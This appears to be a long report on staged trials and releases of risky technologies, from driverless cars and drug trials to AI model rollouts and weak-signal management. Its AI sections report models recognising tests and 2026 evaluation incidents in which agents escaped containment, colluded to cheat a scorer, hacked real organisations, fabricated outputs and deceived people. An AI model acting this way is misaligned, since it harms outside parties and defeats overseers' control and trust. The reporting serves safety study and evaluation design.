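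A larger fleet of 2,500 cars, driven at the same pace, would cover 275 million miles in six months, though it would still need about 21 years to cover 11 billion. But a company with 2,500 cars on public roads around the clock has already begun its rollout. Kalra and Paddock recommended combining road driving with simulations and other tests, followed by pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. They accepted that some uncertainty would remain when the public started using the cars.

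A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objected that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions, so we have some reason to think it is safe before it has driven a mile.

Suppose a car model is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly, and the fleet drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% confident that the model was the safer one should now be about 98% confident, and someone who started at 50% should be at about 84%. Driving can therefore provide useful evidence long before 275 million miles. But the two people still disagree, and the company that built the car will probably be the more confident one. The contributor also accepted that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

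### The TGN1412 drug trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo, in infusions given ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the men in intensive care, reports that five of the six on the drug developed severe headaches after 50 to 90 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, though some had permanent injuries.

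The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that the first man received the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. Since even the quickest headache took 50 minutes to appear, the first man was unlikely to complain before 08:50, when the fifth was due for his infusion. The trial produced a clear warning, but only after almost everyone had received the drug.

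The organisers planned to raise the dose in steps. There would be four doses, the last 50 times the first, with 14 days of observation before each increase. But they treated the first dose as a single step, although no one had ever taken the drug. They had also arranged for a laboratory elsewhere to analyse the blood samples, so the results could not guide the men's treatment as their condition worsened.

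The danger had also been partly foreseen. In a letter on the sponsor's notepaper, an immunologist had named this type of reaction and called the risk low. In monkeys, some of the immune signals involved had peaked about two hours after the dose, which was a reason to wait more than ten minutes between volunteers. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval, and the clinic followed the approved plan.

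The Royal Statistical Society recommended leaving a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge before the next dose. One of its designs treats volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on a placebo. With a day between pairs, the trial would have taken six days to give six men the drug instead of an hour, and would probably have injured one man instead of six. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports in *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* that an official expert group led by Gordon Duff also recommended giving the first dose to only one person.

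Earlier experiments in mice and monkeys had not revealed the danger because the animals were a poor substitute for people. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, reports that scientists later blamed differences between human and monkey immune cells, and seem to have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. A larger trial in monkeys would probably have made the researchers more confident without making the drug safer.

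The trial also shows how much a few cases can reveal. All six men given the drug reacted, and neither of the two given the placebo did. A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.036, which is fairly weak evidence. Yet nobody doubted that the drug caused the reactions, because healthy men given a placebo almost never fall critically ill within a day. When background knowledge is this strong, people shouldn't wait for a larger sample before stopping a test.

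### Adaptive management of fisheries

Fisheries are a harder case because managers can rarely repeat an experiment under the same conditions. They must set a catch limit each year without knowing how many fish the sea can support. In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters helped develop adaptive management, in which managers treat their policies as experiments and revise them as results come in. In the active form of this approach, managers deliberately vary the policy to learn more. If they always allow the catch that currently looks best, they may never find out whether a smaller one would have let the stock recover.

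Adaptive management has had disappointing results. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to use it in fisheries and other ecosystems. In most of them nobody carried out an experiment, and the few experiments that began had serious problems with monitoring. He attributed these failures to too little funding for monitoring, decision-makers who were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people prepared to do the hard work of leading a programme. Walters was one of the method's founders, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

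These are mostly failures to run the method, so they do not show that it produces bad policies when people follow it. But a government that chooses an adaptive plan needs people who will carry it out for decades. In RAND's simulations, the Californian water agency always held its five-year review and acted on the result, whereas a real agency may postpone the review, or hold it and change nothing.

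Even a well-funded experiment may take too long to produce a useful result. Suppose the number of salmon returning to a river typically varies by about 50% from year to year, and a new fishing rule would raise the average by 20%. Researchers would need almost 100 yearly counts under the old rule and as many under the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With five rivers under each rule, that would take about 20 years. It would probably take longer in practice because the counts are not independent. A warm year at sea, for example, affects all the rivers at once.

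Stopping a test is also harder than it seems. If managers cut the catch for ten years to learn how the fish stock responds, some crews will sell their boats before the results arrive. Even if the effects on the fish can be reversed, the effects on the crews may not be, so crews have good reason to oppose the test.

### Harms that appear only at scale

Some harms do not occur in a small trial. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a side street with room for 400 more cars an hour. In a trial with 200 drivers, each saves ten minutes. When 5,000 drivers use the app, the street jams and everyone is late, including people who never installed the app. The rule of three, which requires a fixed rate of harm, doesn't help here because the rate depends on how many people use the app.

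Harm can also accumulate. The coolant from one town's refrigerators had no measurable effect on the ozone layer, but the coolants and sprays used across the industrial world badly damaged it. Other harms come from people who respond to a technology's success. Criminals may ignore a payment system with 500 users and attack it when it has five million. They could also ignore an AI model while only a few customers have it, then target it after a wider release.

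A small trial can detect some harms of widespread use if its users are concentrated in one place. If a company gives a navigation app to every driver in one small town, it will soon see traffic jams that it would miss with the same number of drivers spread across a country. It should then compare the whole town with similar towns, since the jams also delay people who don't use the app. But a trial in one town won't reveal harm that depends on total worldwide use, such as damage to the ozone layer. Detecting that kind of harm requires a theory of how it could arise and measurements to check the theory. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, about a decade before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

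Starting with a small system and expanding it is still usually safer than building a large one at once. The organisers can fix the faults that do appear early, and they have a working version to return to. But each step can bring new kinds of harm, so they should keep monitoring even after the early steps go well.

### The ethics of experimenting on society

A dense trial exposes everyone in the town to the risk, whether or not they agreed to it. Van de Poel thinks new technology in general exposes people in this way. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is. He argues that introducing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society, even if nobody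 calls it one, and should meet ethical standards like those for medical research.

Medical researchers rely heavily on informed consent, which is difficult to apply to technology tests. A company that tests driverless cars cannot identify everyone who will cross the road in front of them. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in any test when an Uber test car killed her in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. If a company had to get everyone's consent, a single resident could veto a technology that might save thousands of lives. The company also cannot fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

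Consent is not enough to protect participants, even when researchers can ask for it. The men in the TGN1412 trial had signed up, but their information sheet said only that the clinic would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". They could hardly have known that ten minutes between doses was too short. The Royal Statistical Society recommended sharing every part of a trial's design with volunteers except who receives the placebo. This would have let a volunteer ask a doctor about the interval, but the experts who approved it would still have been mainly responsible.

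Van de Poel proposes replacing individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, such as an elected council. Since a majority could vote to put the risk on a minority, he adds other protections. People should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. The organisers should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. They should also distribute risks and benefits fairly, reverse any harm they can and compensate for any they cannot.

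These conditions can conflict. Residents cannot withdraw from a driverless-car trial on their own street without moving house or staying indoors. If the organisers keep the cars away from schools and hospitals, they protect vulnerable people but learn less about how the cars behave around such people. Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and offers them as a basis for public debate rather than a way to settle such conflicts.

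Staged trials make it especially hard to share risk fairly, because people in the first step face the greatest uncertainty, while people in later steps benefit from the results. Companies have reasons to start where land is cheap and rules are loose, which may be where people have the least political influence. A city could require a company to run its early steps in several districts, including wealthy ones, and to pay into a compensation fund before the first car arrives. Injured people could then claim from the fund without proving which part of the software was at fault.

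## Staged tests and releases of advanced AI

AI developers rarely give a new model to everyone at once. They test it privately, let their own staff use it, and then widen access over weeks or months. A city can introduce buses in much the same way, but an AI model, unlike a bus, might copy itself or behave more carefully when it notices it is being tested. By 2026, AI models could also do serious damage during a test.

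### From private tests to published weights

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

| Form of release | What it can reveal | Whether the developer can undo it |
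|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation | What the model can do in situations the testers thought of | Yes, if the test stays contained |
| Internal use | Failures during long, ordinary work | Mostly, unless the model damages the company's own systems |
| Selected partners | Faults that appear in other organisations' systems | It can end access, but partners keep what they learned |
| Restricted features | How the public uses the milder functions | Yes |
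| General access | Misuse, rare failures and some effects on society | It can end access, at a cost to people who rely on the model |
| Open weights | Whatever outsiders find when they can inspect and change the model | No |

Internal use can reveal behaviour that a short evaluation misses. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could widely use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent that works through many steps with tools such as a browser. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that staged deployment and live monitoring should matter more than tests before release. At the least, a one-day review is too short for a model that will spend much longer than a day on some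 tasks.

A release to partners tests a model under real conditions, but it reveals almost nothing about deliberate misuse, because the developer chose the partners for being trustworthy. It can also miss rare mistakes. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 requests, and 50 partners make 1,000 requests each, they have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one such mistake.

Small trials reveal less than general access, and they can also miss problems because the developer measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but the trial measured approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

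OpenAI could reverse that update quickly but had more trouble removing a whole model. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

If a danger emerges after a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have downloaded. Users can also remove much of the model's safety training with a modest amount of further training. But open weights let researchers study a model without asking permission, and people who build on them don't depend on one company's prices or decisions. These are good reasons to publish a model if the worst it could do is tolerable.

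### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to stage the release of a language model with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The model could continue a passage of text in convincing prose, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. At first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It published larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

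*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study the model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little danger. Other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

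Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that academics could not check its claims without the full model. The plan also relied on nobody else building the same model, but in August 2019 two master's students at Brown University published their own full-size version, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. But the method had one real strength, because OpenAI already had the largest version when it released the smallest and could test each version before releasing it. A company that releases a model before training a more capable one can't yet test the next model.

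### Whether gradual deployment buys time

OpenAI later adopted gradual release as a general policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people and institutions need time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. If a company improved its models in secret for ten years, society would have to deal with all the changes at once. Releasing weaker models first also lets users find faults while those faults do less harm.

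The main objection to staged releases is that each one can speed up the next. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and Google had a rival product within months. Public success brings in money for larger models and gives competitors a reason to shorten their tests. Businesses also rebuild their work around the product, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Staged releases may therefore give society more time to adapt to each model while causing a dangerous one to arrive sooner.

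As in any staged trial, developers also learn little from each stage if they start the next one before harms have had time to appear. A company that releases a better model every two months will have released four more before it learns about a harm that takes nine months to become visible.

Gradual deployment is more convincing as a safety policy if developers sometimes stop, and occasionally they do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Those concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers and internal tests, so the case supports testing before release more than it supports learning from public use.

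### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. They could use it to repair their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) also reports that in June the American government imposed export controls on a later model, Mythos 5, and on Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access. By the end of the month the government had lifted the controls, and a limited group of approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A developer can withdraw a model like this at short notice only if it has not released the weights.

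OpenAI gave people access to GPT-6 Astra in stages and restricted what they could do with it. *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement said a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to open the stronger functions in steps to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak. A few days between steps is long enough to notice crashes and crude misuse, but too short to see whether criminals have changed how they work.

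In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to a small group of Daybreak customers. It said access would widen over the following weeks to all approved customers in the programme's most advanced tier. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified little of them so far.

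Restricting access is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose attackers get an equally capable open-weight model six months after the defenders, and a typical flaw takes four months to repair. Defenders could then repair the flaws they find in the first two months before attackers get the model, but not those they find later. Shortening repairs by a month would help them as much as extending the head start by a month.

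The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can already use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This is a good reason to approve defenders quickly, but a weaker one for giving everyone the strongest model, since that would help attackers too.

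### Regulatory sandboxes and the EU AI Act

Companies made all of these decisions themselves, apart from the American export controls. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a part in some tests by requiring every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. In a sandbox, the developer and the regulator agree on a plan. The regulator supervises the work, then writes a report that the developer can use as evidence of compliance. The regulator will not fine a developer that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, but the developer remains liable for any damage.

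Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In May 2026, European negotiators reached a provisional deal to move that deadline to 2 August 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a developer that starts a six-month test that day will finish two months after the first of these duties take effect.

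The Act also allows developers to test some high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The developer must submit a plan to a regulator, and the plan normally counts as approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules cover much of what van de Poel asked for, but they suit a hiring tool better than a model that can break into computers, because the theft of a password cannot be reversed.

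They also have little to do with how companies test their most capable models. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real conditions. It doesn't seem to have a provision for laboratory tests that reach real organisations by accident.

The best evidence on whether sandboxes work comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) said that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group went on towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% attracted investment during or after their tests. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms did. Some of the difference may be because the FCA picked promising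 firms, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

There is much less evidence that the sandbox found risks. The FCA described safeguards in individual tests, such as having qualified advisers check automated financial advice. It did not compare customers' losses with losses at similar firms outside the sandbox. The 90% figure could mean that firms repaired their faults before launching, that the FCA had already turned away dangerous firms, or that the tests found little, and investors' enthusiasm doesn't show which explanation is correct.

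Countries may also compete to attract developers, so a regulator that stops a test could lose the firm to a neighbouring country with a more lenient sandbox. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* warns that firms tend to settle where the rules cost them least, though common European rules reduce the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

A trial of an AI model may not show how the model will behave in full use, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and let the cars pollute far more on the road. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests through training, since tests often look unlike ordinary requests.

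Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their runs. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many runs they do. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the rate of harm in tests differs from the rate in real use.

By 2025, models were fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test.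 It may have recognised tests more often than that, because a model can notice a test without saying so.

Safety training can look more effective than it is if a model recognises when it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against instructions, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. o3 is now more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

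A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running on Mythos 5 wrote during a British evaluation in July 2026 that it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". GitHub is a site where programmers share code. The agent still seems to have decided that the programmers it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

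### Tests that reached real organisations

The British case was one of several that became known that summer. Most began with a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of information. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a security evaluation got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

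METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Those who joined the attack most often did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating.

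The test encouraged this persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already got an answer by cheating, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

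The reasoning that OpenAI published in August shows that at least some of the agents understood what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others called it unethical and refused to take part. Early accounts had suggested that the agents did not understand, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not even have considered the attack to be cheating.

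OpenAI says that its products have protections that this evaluation lacked. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The smallest stage of the release was therefore more dangerous in this respect than the public one, even though the usual reason for starting small is to limit harm.

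OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into three real organisations in six runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

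| Model | What happened | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | It suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it |
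| Unreleased research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the company was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of containing none. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the unreleased model but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real.

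A fault at one supplier can affect several developers. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked another organisation during a test. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's containment and monitoring, and who had authorised it to reduce safeguards.

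Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

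Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. A single bad run could therefore make others worse, so the difference between the models is weaker evidence than it looks.

In some runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

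Kumari reports on two follow-up studies, published on 23 October, that made it harder to explain the attack as a misunderstanding. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after repeated messages that its targets were real people outside the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm. When Anthropic restarted the run from a chosen point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to that situation, not to the model's work in general. But the set-up alone cannot explain the attack, because models given the same history behaved so differently.

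The problem also occurs outside hacking tests and in less capable models. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

### Designing safer tests

The organisations took very different lengths of time to notice. AISI's security team saw suspicious traffic on the fourth day and stopped all the runs within an hour. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, though one of its teams had seen related behaviour in May. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it only because it went looking in July.

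Live monitoring would probably have helped all three. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. The company now requires such monitoring for evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. In the most severe cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

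Testers also need records that the agents cannot change. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately produced false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. The false outputs the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the investigators found no sign that agents had altered the original logs, but a more careful agent might be harder to catch.

Some remedies are simple, such as checking every route to the internet before a run, confirming that the task has a legitimate solution, and telling the agent which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented some of its incidents. But AISI's experience with Mythos 5 showed that instructions can't be relied on as the only barrier.

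Developers can also train models to stop when a task seems impossible, as OpenAI now does. Without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, down from 5.51% for the previous version, according to IBTimes Australia. Even if that improvement holds in practice, the model would go out of bounds about 700 times in a million runs. Its training also included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so it may have learned to behave well in similar tests without becoming as reliable elsewhere.

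Outside investigators can check some of these claims if they have enough access. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and were not asked to judge its safeguards or planned fixes. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews in which staff may share confidential information.

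Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Testing agents in a full simulation of the internet would keep real people out of danger and can still expose bad behaviour. According to Kumari, AISI noted that models other than Mythos 5 had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests, tampering with software that their targets rely on. But a simulation is never quite like the real internet, and more capable models are more likely to detect the difference. A good result from this safer kind of test may therefore be harder to trust.

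## Weak signals and false alarms

One of OpenAI's teams had seen related behaviour two months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. People in any large organisation notice many odd things, and most lead to nothing, so a reason to act that looks obvious in retrospect may not have been obvious at the time. Anyone watching for early signs of trouble has to decide which ones deserve a response before knowing how events will turn out.

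### Ansoff's levels of knowledge

Igor Ansoff, a scholar of business strategy, introduced weak signals as a management idea after the oil embargo of 1973. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) begins by observing that most of the firms the embargo surprised already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Ansoff thought that if such firms waited for information good enough for a detailed plan, crises would keep surprising them, but that any earlier information would be too vague to plan with.

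Ansoff's solution was to match the response to how much managers know. He defined a signal's strength as the manager's level of knowledge about the threat or opportunity behind it. Mankelwicz and Kitahara's *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals* lists his five levels and explains that a signal is weak at the first two. The table applies the levels to an invented hospital group that buys an important drug from one foreign factory. Ansoff allowed a range of responses at each level, so the last column is approximate.

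| Level | What managers know | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something may be changing | Deliveries have become irregular | Watch deliveries more closely |
| 2 | Where the change comes from | The factory has quality problems | Find out which patients need the drug, and avoid relying on the factory any more than they do now |
| 3 | How large the effect will be, and roughly when | Deliveries could halve within six months | Train staff to use a substitute and look for other suppliers |
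| 4 | Which responses are available | Two other suppliers could deliver | Choose one and place a first order |
| 5 | What each response would achieve | The larger supplier could cover 90% of patients at twice the price | Plan and budget in detail |

Much like Collingridge, Ansoff wanted the early responses to be cheap and to keep options open. According to Mankelwicz and Kitahara, he thought managers' main mistake was investigating weak signals too little and too late, rather than missing them altogether.

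Organisations do not always learn things in this order. The hospital group may already know of a second supplier before it has any idea how bad the shortage will be, in which case it could skip a step. Ansoff doesn't seem to have published any cases of a firm using the whole system, so it is better treated as a way to organise decisions than as a tested method.

### How organisations screen signals out

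Ansoff later described three filters that a signal must pass before an organisation acts on it. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains how they work. The surveillance filter consists of the methods people use to collect information. If the hospital's computer records only whether a delivery arrived, nobody will notice that deliveries are getting later. The mentality filter consists of the beliefs people use to interpret what they see, so managers who have never had a drug shortage may blame the delays on bad weather. The power filter consists of people who would lose influence if others took the signal seriously. A manager who negotiated the exclusive contract with the factory has a reason to delay the pharmacists' report.

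Widening the filters also lets more irrelevant information through. Ilmola and Kuusi expected group discussion to deepen people's understanding of a signal but reduce the variety of signals they consider, since groups tend to settle on a shared view. So in their 2004 work with an energy company, they collected employees' observations anonymously and sent each participant 40 random ones to rate. They noted that few researchers had studied filtering as it happened, partly because organisations seldom record the signals they discard.

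People can see a signal and still fail to understand it. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, saw a video of the iPhone's launch and decided the phone was too expensive and inconvenient to be a serious competitor. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, van Veen and Ortt (2021) attribute his mistake to not knowing about the new subscription model that would make the phone affordable.

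*Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) argues that many firms detect weak signals well but dismiss them as anomalies. It cites Kodak, which noticed the shift to digital photography, and Xerox, which saw the rise of the graphical user interface. These cases are famous because dismissing the signal was so costly, and there is no similar list of strange products that firms were right to ignore.

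Shankar and colleagues recommend small experiments for learning more. They studied a German transport company, where one of them works, and its 139 trial projects with start-ups. About 15 innovations from these projects ended up in the company's products, services or processes. If each came from a different project, roughly one project in nine succeeded in this way, which may be a good return if the trials were cheap. But the study had no comparison company, so it can't show whether the experiments worked better than discussion would have.

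### What "weak" means

Researchers have never agreed on what makes a signal weak. Van Veen and Ortt examined 152 papers and found that, among the 68 that described weak signals specifically, the most common description appeared only five times. They proposed defining a signal's weakness as its distance from the perceiver's frame of reference. By this definition, the same delivery record could be a weak signal to a hospital director and a strong one to a pharmacist who used to work at the factory.

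Practitioners often use a simpler test. Sitra's *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from a Finnish public foundation, describes a weak signal as something that has already happened but seems strange, surprising or ridiculous to the observer. This definition encourages people to mention things they would otherwise keep to themselves. But most ideas that seem ridiculous never become important, so the test is better for collecting signals than for choosing between them.

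Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether weak signals exist independently of the people who notice them. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025) describes critics who consider the weak signal a metaphor, whereas researchers who search texts with software assume that the signals already exist in the texts. Venugopal's case studies suggest that software did little to help experts find weak signals, because they already knew much of what it produced, but that novices found it useful. This is consistent with the view that a signal's weakness depends on what the observer already knows.

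The evidence on whether any of this helps organisations is thin. Of the 116 papers Venugopal reviewed, 48% were conceptual, and some of the empirical studies are very small. *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* (van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub, 2019), for example, reports interviews with 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies. Some of the managers deliberately looked for unfamiliar signals and postponed judgement until they had talked to people with different views. Managers of failing companies may have the same habits, but the study included none of them for comparison.

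The main interview question also asked for a time when important information had led the company to do something new. Managers answering it will mostly remember signals that proved useful. The interviewers asked about uncertainties and failures too, but a manager can't easily recall a signal she dismissed and never thought about again.

### Pearl Harbor and the noise people forget

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with RAND, made the most influential case that early warnings are hard to recognise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she examined what American officials knew before Japan attacked the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. In her terms, borrowed from communications engineering, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick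 them out from the noise.

In 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. That September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. After the attack, this looked like a request for a target map. At the time, Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, including Manila and Panama, so analysts could interpret the Honolulu message as another request of the same kind.

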